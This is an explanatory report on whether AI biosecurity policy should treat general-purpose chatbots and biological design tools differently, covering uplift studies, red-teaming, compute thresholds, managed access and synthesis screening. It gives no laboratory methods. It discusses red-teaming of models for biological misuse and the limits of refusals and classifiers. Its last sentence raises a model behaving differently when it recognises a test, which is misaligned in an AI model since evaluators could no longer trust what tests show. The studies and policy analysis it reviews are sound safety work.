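# Separate Rules for Chatbots and Biological Design Tools in AI Biosecurity Policy

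## The two kinds of AI tool and where the proposal came from

Biosecurity policy aims to keep people from turning pathogens and toxins into weapons, and to limit the harm from laboratory accidents. Since about 2023, a good part of it has concerned artificial intelligence. Analysts distinguish general-purpose chatbots, which anyone can question in ordinary language, from biological design tools, which specialists use to design proteins and other biological agents. The two seem to pose different dangers, and several analysts have concluded that governments should handle them differently, with different tests before release, conditions of access or criteria for when legal requirements apply. The proposal grew out of a handful of papers from 2023 and 2024, some of which proposed much less than separate rules.

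### What goes in and what comes out

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are large language models (LLMs) that companies offer through conversation. An LLM is an AI model trained mainly on text. A user needs no training to type a question or a task and get back text, such as an explanation, a plan or computer code. Batalis points out in *AI and Biorisk*, an explainer for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the model builds its answer by predicting plausible sequences of words, and that nobody checks the facts before the user reads them.

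A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or gene sequences, that helps to design proteins or other biological agents. RFdiffusion, which came from academic research, takes a geometric specification, such as the shape of a molecule that a new protein should attach to, and returns the three-dimensional outline of a protein that might fit. ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, takes a partial description of a protein (some of its sequence, structure or function) and fills in the rest. The output is a string of letters or a file of coordinates, which means little to a layperson. By Batalis's account, users in 2023 had to decide what biological system to work on, pick a suitable tool, set its physical parameters and choose among the candidates it produced. This took scientific and programming expertise, and novices were unlikely to manage it.

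Some models that matter for biosecurity don't design anything. A model that predicts protein structures, for example, can still be used in someone else's design project, so Batalis (2024), in *Anticipating Biological Risk*, preferred a broader term. This report uses "biological tool" for that wider class, which includes models that predict or analyse biology as well as those that design. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

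The boundary of the class is less settled than the examples suggest. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) includes any model trained on large amounts of biological data or able to manipulate such data in a meaningful way, so a sufficiently capable LLM would count as a biological model too. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) defines the class by training on data other than natural language, which would exclude an ordinary chatbot however good at biology it became. Anyone drafting separate rules would have to choose between these definitions.

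Developers also distribute the two kinds of tool differently. ChatGPT and Claude run on their makers' servers, where the maker can refuse a request or close an account. Many biological tools come from academic groups that have a strong tradition of openness and, as Batalis notes, often lack the money to host a controlled service, so they publish their tools for anyone to run and alter. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* describes one such release, of the code and technical information for Evo 2, a more recent model that works on DNA sequences.

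A biological design is a file on a computer, and it harms no one until somebody makes the thing it describes. Making it takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill, and the result may not behave as predicted. Batalis compares this to drug development, where more than 90 per cent of new drugs fail in trials on patients even after promising laboratory and animal results. Governments can also intervene when someone tries to make a design, whatever kind of AI produced it. The measure usually proposed is synthesis screening, in which makers of synthetic DNA and RNA check what customers order and who they are.

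### Sandbrink's two-by-two scheme

The term "biological design tool" comes from Jonas Sandbrink, a doctoral researcher at the University of Oxford. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) sorts the risks of AI in biology by the kind of tool behind them. Its central scheme has four cells and assumes that no safeguards are in place.

| | Without LLMs | With LLMs |
|---|---|---|
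| **Without biological design tools** | The status quo: most people cannot get hold of biological agents, and few actors could do large-scale harm | More people can reach the capabilities that already exist |
| **With biological design tools** | The ceiling of capabilities rises | The ceiling rises, and more people can reach it |

Moving right in the table represents lower barriers, which let more people do harm that experts could already do. Moving down represents a higher ceiling of harm, which means someone could do worse harm than anyone could before.

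Sandbrink assigned LLMs mainly to the horizontal move because they make existing knowledge easier to get and use. An LLM can pull together scattered sources, explain them at a beginner's level and raise points the beginner did not know to ask about. It could also help with planning and with troubleshooting in the laboratory. Sandbrink's historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose biological weapons programme failed. One hypothesis is that it failed partly because its lead scientist misunderstood some basic points. An LLM might have corrected those misunderstandings, though Sandbrink grants that the programme had other problems.

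The obvious objection is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by practice and seldom write down. Sandbrink responded by distinguishing three kinds. An AI assistant would remain largely unable to supply muscle memory, such as skill with a pipette, at least until robots did the handling. It could more plausibly supply small undocumented adjustments that an expert could explain if asked, and knowledge spread across several specialisms. In 2023, it was an open question how much of the barrier each kind accounted for.

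The argument about design tools concerns people who already have skills and resources. Some biologists think that evolution keeps the worst traits of natural pathogens in check, but someone deliberately designing a pathogen would not be bound by that limit. More predictable agents would also give states less reason for restraint. The United States never included the biological weapons it developed in the 1960s in its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed friendly troops. Sandbrink also expected new designs to strain controls based on lists of known agents and sequences.

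None of this rested on much data, and Sandbrink called the risks "still largely speculative". The paper does cite a one-hour exercise in which students without scientific training used chatbots to gather worrying information. But the exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI tool than with ordinary resources. Sandbrink also described the biological design tools of 2023 as limited to proteins with relatively simple, single functions. That description is now out of date, because researchers have since used models trained on genomes to generate new bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), according to *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*. Gavi cautions that this does not show AI can design a pandemic virus.

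The scheme describes only what each kind of tool mainly does. Sandbrink wrote that design tools might also lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory testing, and that LLMs given further training on biological data might become the most powerful design tools of all. The bottom right-hand cell is there because Sandbrink already expected the two kinds to converge, which would limit how long the distinction held. An LLM could serve as a plain-language front end to a design tool, help its user turn a finished design into something physical, or eventually outdo the specialised tools at design itself. Sandbrink also anticipated AI agents, which are LLMs set up to plan, write code and operate other software over many steps.

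Sandbrink's recommendations differ between versions of the paper. The late 2023 version organizes its advice by measure and applies it to AI tools in general, calling for independent evaluation before release, a careful weighing of open publication against security, and mandatory synthesis screening. An earlier version split the advice by kind of tool. It recommended controls on who can use LLMs and for what, while for design tools it relied on monitoring, law enforcement and norms against biological weapons, with managed access (use only by people who meet set conditions) for a risky subset. This earlier version is probably the closest thing the proposal has to a starting point.

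Others soon adopted the vocabulary. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, cited Sandbrink and used the same two mechanisms, lower barriers and a higher ceiling, in its comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

### The CSET explainer

In a late 2023 explainer, Steph Batalis adopts Sandbrink's two kinds of tool but also asks what a user could have done without AI. Batalis divides users into scientific novices and people with scientific training, and the answer differs between the two groups.

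| User | No AI | With a chatbot | With a biological design tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | Can learn the basics from public sources; more likely to attempt a known agent than a new one; short of laboratory experience | Gathers information more easily; unclear whether this beats an internet search | Unlikely to use the tool successfully |
| **Trained scientist** | Can already produce known agents and modify them | Saves time on routine tasks; core abilities unchanged | Could design more dangerous agents, with less trial and error in the laboratory |

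Much of the explainer's argument depends on the "no AI" column. Basic biological knowledge is already common. More than 237,000 students took the Advanced Placement Biology exam in 2022, after a high-school course that includes the principles of genetic engineering. A chatbot that explains those principles adds little, unless it also draws in people who had assumed they could not make such weapons, a possibility Batalis takes seriously. The explainer is calmer in tone than Sandbrink's paper, partly because it assesses only the tools of autumn 2023, whereas most of Sandbrink's argument is about possible future developments.

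Batalis concluded from the table that policymakers should first define the scenario that worries them, meaning a particular kind of person using a particular tool for a particular purpose, and then choose a measure that addresses it. For example, the US executive order on AI of October 2023 provided that federally funded researchers should buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. A university laboratory that depends on federal grants would risk losing them by not complying, so the condition is a suitable measure if the worry is an accident or a careless project in such a laboratory.

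The condition does not apply to a lone attacker, who has no grant to lose, or to privately funded laboratories. It also does not require suppliers to screen everyone. As Batalis explained in 2024, the order restricted what federal money could buy but left screening optional. To reach the lone attacker, a government would need another instrument, such as a duty on suppliers to screen regardless of who is paying.

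Batalis argues for matching measures to scenarios but does not draft separate rules for chatbots and design tools. The argument does not lead directly to separate rules either, because the same chatbot matters differently in the hands of a novice and an expert, and one measure, synthesis screening, can serve against both.

### RAND's part, and the calls for separate treatment

RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, also studied this problem, mostly by looking at LLMs. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) reported preliminary findings from a red-teaming study, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model. Mouton and colleagues published the final results in January 2024. According to RAND's abstract, LLMs of that generation did not measurably change the risk of an attack. The study covered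 only LLMs and, as Walsh (2024) stressed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, only the planning of an attack. It made no comparison with design tools that could support separate rules.

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023), a RAND scientist speaking in a personal capacity, recommended six concrete federal actions to the US Senate. They included security requirements and independent assessments for frontier models. Alstott suggested a compute threshold of 10^26, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Two further actions dealt with gene synthesis. The list included no separate rules for design tools, and a specialised model trained with far less computation would fall below the suggested threshold.

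RAND's other contribution was a comment in *Nature* on 28 November 2024, written by three people from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and two from RAND. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) starts from tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory of how well OpenAI's GPT-4o helps people with standard laboratory tasks, and argues that much more is needed. It urges governments to establish faster which risks deserve most attention and what testing and mitigation would be adequate. It also raises concerns about the use of AI to design pathogens with worrying new properties. But calling for priorities and tests is not the same as calling for separate regimes, so these publications don't justify crediting RAND with that proposal.

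Clearer calls for separate rules came from other sources. The executive order of October 2023 set a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological data, at a thousandth of the compute threshold for other models, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes in *Risky Business*. A month later, Moulange and colleagues argued in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) that proposals written with LLMs in mind might work less well for design tools. In August 2024, researchers from Johns Hopkins and Stanford went further in *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science*. They asked national governments to pass laws with mandatory rules to keep advanced biological models from contributing substantially to large-scale harm.

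CSET made its plainest statement in December 2024, in reply to questions from the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST. In *RFI Response*, Batalis and Venkatram (2024) added a third kind of system, automated laboratory platforms, to chatbots and design tools, and wrote that the systems' different users, outputs and capabilities "necessitate targeted safety evaluations". For a chatbot, an evaluator might ask whether it answers biological questions correctly and whether it helps more than the internet does. For a design tool, the evaluator would look at how accurate and feasible its predictions are, and what expertise a user needs to benefit from them. Batalis and Venkatram applied this argument only to safety evaluations, not to licensing, liability or a separate statute for each kind of tool.

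## The case for different measures for each kind of tool

The fullest arguments for separate treatment come from two publications with ties to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. Moulange and colleagues, two of whom worked at GovAI, presented *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* at a machine-learning workshop in 2023. Halstead (2024) made a similar case in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, on GovAI's blog. Their mostly practical argument is that governments were drawing up measures that relied on a few rich companies training very large models and running them on their own servers, and hardly any of this was true of design tools.

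Moulange and colleagues listed 25 possible measures for design tools, from export controls to watermarks in AI-generated designs. They judged seven to be particularly promising:

- evaluations that check a model for dangerous capabilities;
- channels through which users can report worrying behaviour or security flaws;
- structured access, in which a developer hosts the tool and decides who may do what with it;
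- "know your customer" checks on users, like those that banks make;
- synthesis screening;
- better security for laboratory equipment, including the machines that make DNA;
- publicly funded infrastructure for sharing models safely.

They chose the seven measures through discussion, based on feasibility and likely effect, and described their proposals as theoretical. Several were already in use or under discussion for general-purpose AI. The case for separate treatment is therefore only partly a case for new measures, and much of it concerns which existing measures would be most effective for each kind of tool and who would have to pay for them.

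| Measure | How it works | Hosted chatbots | Biological design tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute threshold** | Legal duties begin when training passes a set number of operations | A fair guide in 2023, since bigger training runs gave more capable models; weaker now | Most models fall far below it, and size says little about risk |
| **Voluntary commitments** | Developers promise to test and secure their models | A government can deal with a handful of companies | Hundreds of small groups in many countries would have to agree |
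| **Red-teaming** | Testers try to get harmful output | Experts can compare the answers with what they already know | A successful test may create a new dangerous design |
| **Access controls** | Developers check users, refuse requests and monitor use | The company runs the model, so it can enforce its rules | They fail once anyone can download the tool |
| **Synthesis screening** | DNA and RNA makers check orders and customers | Useful, especially against known agents | Useful, but new designs are harder to recognise |

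### Compute thresholds

With a compute threshold, a government doesn't have to judge every model, because only developers who pass the threshold must report their model or test it. This shortcut was reasonable for LLMs because larger training runs had tended to produce more capable models, and the largest needed hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. GPT-4, the leading LLM of 2023, reportedly cost about $63 million to train.

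Moulange and colleagues compared this with RoseTTAFold, a popular open-source model that predicts how proteins fold. Its developers trained it for four weeks on eight chips. On conservative assumptions this took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, and it would have cost about $10,000 at the cloud prices of September 2023. The US executive order of that October put the reporting threshold for biological models at 10^23. The gap is

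10^23 ÷ (3.7 × 10^20) ≈ 270.

A developer could thus train a model with about 270 times as much computation as RoseTTAFold needed before having to report it. The paper rounds this up to three orders of magnitude. Under the 10^26 threshold for general-purpose models, the factor is about 270,000.

If a government lowered the threshold enough to include RoseTTAFold, it would have to regulate $10,000 projects in university laboratories, most of them harmless, and it would still be assuming that bigger models are riskier. Halstead doubts that this holds for biological tools, because they differ so much from one another. A small model that excels at one narrow task might add more risk than a large one with broad abilities, though Halstead treats this as an open question. Some evidence of the variety comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. It reports that the top protein language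 models use about ten times as much training compute as the top specialised models, which predict particular properties such as structure. A single threshold could therefore separate the two families for reasons unrelated to risk.

Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) gives more recent figures. It surveys 1,196 models released since September 2024, only a small subset of which have compute estimates. Those estimates run from 10^17 operations, a millionth of the 10^23 threshold, to 10^24, which is ten times the threshold but only about a hundredth of a frontier AI training run. So the threshold covers some models, as it did in 2024, when Halstead could name three publicly known models that appeared to exceed it. But it selects the models trained with the most compute. Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on data than on compute, and that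 compute may matter even less for the capabilities that could help with misuse.

Growth in compute has not closed the gap either. Halstead estimated that the compute used to train biological sequence models had risen eight- to tenfold a year for six years. At that rate, the hardware for the largest training runs would have cost around $400 million in 2026, but Halstead expected growth to slow well before then. Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found that compute grew rapidly from 2017 to 2021 and much more slowly afterwards. Epoch AI's 2026 survey puts the cost of a run of 10^24 operations in the high millions of dollars.

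Compute has also become a weaker guide to LLMs' capabilities. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, had said that a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June.

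Even 10^25 is ten times the largest biological training run in Epoch AI's survey, so the change would not affect design tools. But it somewhat weakens the argument for separate treatment. In 2023 one could say that compute was a workable measure for LLMs but not for design tools. If compute no longer sorts LLMs reliably, governments have to find out what a model can do in both cases, and the remaining difference is how they can do so safely.

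### Voluntary commitments

In July 2023, seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect unreleased model weights from theft. A government can negotiate with seven companies and notice if one of them breaks a commitment. Moulange and colleagues expected the same approach to go more slowly with design tools. A regulator would have to consult and keep track of many more developers, often academic laboratories or start-ups without the money or expertise for strong cybersecurity. Developers could also work from another country if one adopted strict rules. Halstead concluded that governments wanting safeguards on these tools would have to rely more heavily on regulation.

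The record since then fits that expectation. In Epoch AI's survey, 95 per cent of frontier LLMs had documented safeguards, against 1.4 per cent of the other models. Only 2.5 per cent of all the models had a documented risk assessment before release, and 60 per cent of those were frontier LLMs. Most biological tools pose little risk, as Halstead says, so a missing safeguard is often no failing, and Epoch AI did not check whether the safeguards it counted were effective. Still, harmless tools alone cannot explain such a large gap, given how few developers had assessed whether their tools were harmless.

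Protein designers have drawn up community commitments on responsible development, which allow for limiting access to a tool if someone identifies a risk. The field is also more concentrated than it looks from the number of developers. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey adapt an existing one, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. Companies also account for a much larger share of the 72 models that Epoch AI classed as notable than of the whole survey, although those 72 include the frontier LLMs. Promises from a few influential developers could therefore cover many later tools, but they would come too late for base models already in circulation.

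### Red-teaming and the alternative

When experts red-team a chatbot for biological risk, they mostly test whether it can help a non-expert find or use dangerous information that specialists already have. Because the experts know this information, they can recognise a correct answer without producing new knowledge about biological weapons.

The main worry about a biological design tool is that it might help someone produce a new dangerous agent, so a thorough red-teamer would have to ask it for one. If the tool succeeded, the testers would have a new design that they had to keep secret. To find out whether it worked, they might have to make the agent and study it in a laboratory, which would be difficult and highly risky. Halstead therefore wants policymakers to be more cautious about calling for red-teaming of design tools, and quotes the protein designers' own view that evaluations "should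 be undertaken with precaution to avoid creating roadmaps for misuse".

Moulange and colleagues seem less worried, since they include evaluations for dangerous capabilities among their seven favoured measures. The disagreement is narrower than this suggests, because by evaluations they mainly mean benchmarks, and they list red-teaming as a separate measure outside the seven. A benchmark can consist of problems with known answers, so evaluators can measure how well a model predicts without requesting a new design. They learn less about what the model could do at the limit of its abilities, which is the focus of concerns about a higher ceiling of harm. The contrast with chatbots also depends on chatbots repeating what experts know, since testers of an LLM that can do original biology would face the same hazard.

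Halstead instead proposes that governments use published literature to assess the risk, as researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had also suggested. Officials would first list potentially dangerous capabilities and estimate how much risk a tool with each of them would create. They would then search academic and industry papers for signs that released tools have those capabilities, and repeat the exercise regularly. They would keep the results confidential, because even a summary of public papers can draw attention to dangerous capabilities. A worrying result might lead to closer tests, guidance for developers or new legal requirements. Halstead thinks that governments may eventually need to approve especially risky tools before publication.

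This approach is cheap, and Epoch AI's survey suggests that it is feasible. The team started from roughly 34,000 papers, used LLMs to filter them and extract basic facts about each model, and reviewed the notable models by hand. But judging how dangerous a capability is takes more expertise than recording what developers have documented, as the survey did. The greater weakness is that officials would be reading about tools that are already out, and nobody can take back published weights. A literature review can inform the rules for the next tool, but it can't replace some kind of check before release, and the advocates of separate treatment have no method for that as well developed as red-teaming is for chatbots.

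### Controlling access

A company that hosts a chatbot can refuse requests, close accounts, monitor use, and filter prompts and responses. Users don't have a copy of the model, so they can't remove these protections. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), in its *Research Agenda for Safeguarding AI-Bio Capabilities* (2024), described this kind of hosting as a promising approach already in use for frontier models.

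Refusals work, to the extent that they do, because people make requests to chatbots in words, which can reveal their purpose. Some design tools take only technical input, such as the positions of atoms, and NTI's list of open questions includes what in such input could reveal the user's intent. Checking the output is no easier. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) call restrictions based on such checks "fundamentally ill-suited to biology" because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do. They propose checking users instead, with a three-tier system inspired by anti-money-laundering rules.

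Managed access is the broader version of that idea. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would match the conditions of access to a tool's risk level, and offers guidance on who counts as a legitimate user and how to verify it. Harmless tools could stay open to everyone, while riskier ones would be available only to people whose identity and purpose had been checked. Managed access also lets developers see how people use a tool, which no one can do after a free download.

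All of this requires somebody to host the tool. Structured access is incompatible with open weights, as Moulange and colleagues acknowledge, and Halstead wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of cutting-edge biological tools were open source. In Epoch AI's count, developers had published the weights of about 23 per cent of models, the code for running them for 58 per cent and the training data for 46 per cent. Open weights are thus less common than the earlier debate implied, but only 3.8 per cent of models were available solely through an interface that the developer controls. Withholding the weights also achieves less for a design tool than for a chatbot, because many more people can afford to repeat a $10,000 training run than a $63 million one.

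Not all chatbots are hosted either, since several companies publish LLMs with open weights. NTI called the robustness of built-in safeguards questionable in such cases. For access, the important distinction is between hosted and downloadable models. In 2023 it roughly matched the distinction between chatbots and design tools because of who was making them.

Many biologists object to managed access on principle. Free access to code, data and methods lets other scientists reproduce a result, find its errors and build on it. In May 2024, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, without its code. Academics criticised the decision, and the company soon announced plans to publish the code. Some funders and journals require openness. Managed access could also be unfair, because a researcher at a little-known institute in a poor country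 may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than someone at a famous university.

The usual reply is that restrictions need only apply to a small number of tools, and that a hosted service can widen access in some respects. A laboratory without powerful computers can't do much with a large model that it has to run itself. NTI recommends secure, easy-to-use interfaces and transparent, consistently applied criteria for users. In *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, Carter and Wheeler suggest a pilot platform that would offer resources and collaboration features to attract developers. Much of this would need public funding, which is why Moulange and colleagues include model-sharing infrastructure among their seven proposed measures.

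CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, is trying out managed access in its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI system that combines data and tools from many sources. CEPI says a key challenge is making sure that responsible users anywhere in the world can get what they need, and it discussed the problem with the World Health Organization's Africa office at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026.

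The reply holds if someone can say which tools to restrict. Moulange and colleagues saw this as a main difficulty because there was no agreement on which properties make a design tool dangerous. Without that agreement, a government could restrict too much and lose scientists' support, or restrict too little and leave the riskiest tools openly available to download. The problem is less serious for hosted chatbots because the company can still tighten its rules after release.

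### Synthesis screening

Synthesis screening is the only one of the five measures that does not depend on the kind of tool, because a supplier can check an order without knowing whether the customer used a chatbot, a design tool or no AI at all. Halstead recommends making screening mandatory, and Moulange and colleagues include it among the seven measures they favour.

The supplier compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern, and passes close matches on for further review. It also checks whether the customer and their institution are genuine and whether the stated purpose is plausible, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) describes customer checks as an independent safeguard against deliberate misuse, but not a substitute for checking the sequence.

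The balance between sequence screening and customer checks differs with the kind of AI. A novice with a chatbot is more likely to attempt a known agent, which comparison with known sequences is best at finding. Someone skilled with a design tool might order something that less closely resembles anything in the database, making customer checks more important. Carter and Wheeler propose another link between the design and ordering stages, in which a design tool would attach signed information about how a design was made, and the supplier could consult it when the order arrived. This measure would be specific to design tools, but it would support screening that applies whichever kind of tool was used.

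Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence of how well screening detects AI-designed material in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. They tested four screening programs whose makers had recently updated them for this purpose. They divided about 5,500 sequences, mainly AI-redesigned versions of proteins of concern, into short fragments and submitted these to the programs as if they were orders, along with about 1,000 harmless sequences for comparison. Two of the programs detected the fragments robustly without further changes, at lengths below those that the 2024 US screening framework required, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before.

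The result is encouraging for the screening programs that Wittmann and colleagues tested, though several team members work for companies that make or use such software. It applies to today's design tools, and the team expects screening by sequence to become less effective as those tools improve. It also doesn't apply to suppliers that don't screen orders at all.

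## Whether the division holds when AI agents run biological tools

The case for separate measures assumes that chatbots mainly help novices, that design tools mainly let experts do worse harm, and that people need expertise to run a design tool. Sandbrink expected the third assumption to become less true as LLMs learned to operate other software. Researchers have since found evidence that weakens all three.

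### Chatbots, novices and experts

In RAND's red-team study of January 2024, Mouton and colleagues had 15 small teams play attackers and plan a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to work on one of four scenarios. The main comparison was between four teams that had only the internet and eight that also had one of two LLMs from the summer of 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans on a nine-point scale. The teams with LLMs scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64), and no team produced a plan the experts considered satisfactory.

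The study provides little evidence about novices, because most of the 12 teams were supposed to include someone with relevant biology experience. Two extra teams without that experience used an LLM, and their plans came last and third from last, but there was no internet-only novice team to compare them with. Walsh objects that a larger study might have found the same differences significant. In RAND's case that would have meant that LLMs made the plans worse, so the objection shows only that 12 teams were too few to settle the question either way. OpenAI's own test of GPT-4, which Walsh discusses alongside RAND's, found at most a mild uplift in gathering information. Critics disputed the statistical correction that kept the result from being significant.

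Both studies covered only information and planning. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested laboratory work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading LLMs of mid-2025, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that modelled the production of a virus. In the LLM group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the internet group.

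So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the actual rates, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The LLM group did, however, do better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated an uplift of about 1.4-fold for a typical task, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems likely, though the data are also compatible with none.

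Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits Sandbrink's doubt that an AI assistant could teach manual skill. The trial tested people with four hours of training in using LLMs, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced LLMs, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over its design.

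AI agents look much stronger when they do the work themselves. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight LLM agents on three tasks that require both biology and programming. Human biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience did the same tasks, with up to five hours for each. Liu and colleagues report that, after correcting for refusals, all the agents outperformed the median expert on every task. However, three of the models refused one task every time, so the comparison doesn't measure their ability on it. The agents did best when they could draw on published methods and worst when they had to work out something new.

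The experts' average scores ranged from 20 to 33 per cent, and some of their errors were in programming. The benchmark thus partly reflects how few biologists are also good programmers, but many biological tools demand both skills. Liu and colleagues also had an LLM write the instructions for a laboratory robot, and all three experiments succeeded after the model corrected its errors. Three runs of a well-documented routine are a small sample, but they suggest that the exception Sandbrink made for robots may matter.

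The benchmark and the laboratory trial are compatible. Hong and colleagues measured what novices achieved with an LLM's advice, while Liu and colleagues measured what agents achieved at a computer without a novice involved. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad may gain little from a chatbot but much more from an agent that delivers finished work.

The evidence about experts comes from Anthropic's monitoring of its own users. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which the company published in September 2026, describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. All the users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. Two cases involved work that could make viruses more dangerous, one was a grant application focused on weakening a virus, and two concerned toxins and had largely medical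 aims.

The models helped much more in some cases than in others. In one of the virus cases, Anthropic's safeguards had limited the researcher to its weakest models, and the company judged their help to be mainly clerical. For the grant application, a much stronger model drafted the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan in about an hour. Anthropic selected the cases as illustrations and withheld the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. The company does not present the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

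Still, they are hard to reconcile with a policy that treats chatbots as a problem of novices. Batalis's 2023 table described chatbots as saving trained scientists time without changing what they could do. Anthropic says it can no longer give that kind of assurance about its current models. It had also designed its biological classifier to keep novices from obtaining known weapons, so the classifier did little to impede the toxin research. The company concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users, a form of the managed access that NTI had worked out for biological tools.

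### Design tools and the ceiling of harm

The main evidence on design tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published in September 2025. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index rated 13 of 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning they needed case-by-case follow-up assessment. The 57 were the most advanced of more than 1,100 tools, so the result does not mean that nearly a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous.

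Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, explain that the index prioritised tools by maturity, availability and potential for misuse. Only some of these criteria concern the ceiling of harm. Availability is about how many people can get hold of a tool, so an openly published tool would rank above an identical one with restricted access. That makes sense for deciding what governments should look at first, but a Red rating does not measure how much worse an expert's weapon could become.

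In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed research on both LLMs and biological tools. They found the studies immature, often speculative and sometimes short on methodological detail, and concluded that the literature did not show an immediate risk from the AI of the time. Their review predates the index and the agents of 2026, so its conclusion about current risk is out of date. Its criticism of the methods holds up better, because an index can identify worrying functions, but laboratory work is needed to test whether a design does what the tool predicts.

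Lee and colleagues, who take the risk seriously, acknowledge that current tools often need extensive filtering and laboratory testing to identify the good designs. The AI-generated bacteriophages show that some designs do work. It is therefore reasonable to worry about a higher ceiling of harm, though there is little direct evidence for it. That evidence is unlikely to improve much, because the decisive experiment would be to make the dangerous agent.

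Design tools may also lower barriers. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, says open-source biological tools, like LLMs, could help inexperienced people in the near term. How much these tools help depends largely on whether such people can run them.

### Agents that choose and run the tools

In 2023, Batalis thought a novice was unlikely to use a design tool successfully. In an experiment published at RAND in June 2026, Lee and colleagues examined whether an AI agent could remove that obstacle. They tested seven LLMs released between February and April 2026, four closed and three with open weights.

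The agents, which had web access, first answered 61 questions about which tool to use for a job. Each question came in two forms, one listing 53 tools and one with no options. On the 32 questions that described only a function, such as generating protein structures, many models scored around 80 per cent. On the other 29, which described a biological project with some element of risk, many scored between about 30 and 70 per cent. Refusals explain part of the drop, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The two sets contained different questions, so the gap may also reflect a difference in difficulty.

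Lee and colleagues then asked the agents to operate two tools marked as high priorities in the Global Risk Index: EVEscape, which predicts how viral proteins may change, and ESM3, a protein design model. Agents had ten attempts at each version of a task. Agents that attempted a task could usually complete it, but seldom every time, and a single data-handling error often ruined an otherwise sensible attempt. Giving them more biological information did not reliably help. Lee and colleagues think a diligent user could have prevented many of these failures by checking the work and asking questions, even without knowing the tool beforehand, but they did not test this.

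Two of the strongest closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, mostly refused or were blocked when a task involved viral proteins, but Lee and colleagues regard refusals as a brittle defence. On a task with a harmless protein, the open-weight models performed about as well as the closed ones, although the task was too easy to show whether they differ in more advanced design.

The study tested only whether agents could operate the tools at a basic level. The tools came already installed, the agents used each one separately, and nobody checked whether the proteins would work. The study also had no human comparison group, so it cannot measure how much uplift an agent gives a novice. The ban on follow-up conversation probably made the agents look less useful than they would be in practice. Other factors could have biased the results in either direction, since a model may, for example, behave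 differently when it recognises a test.

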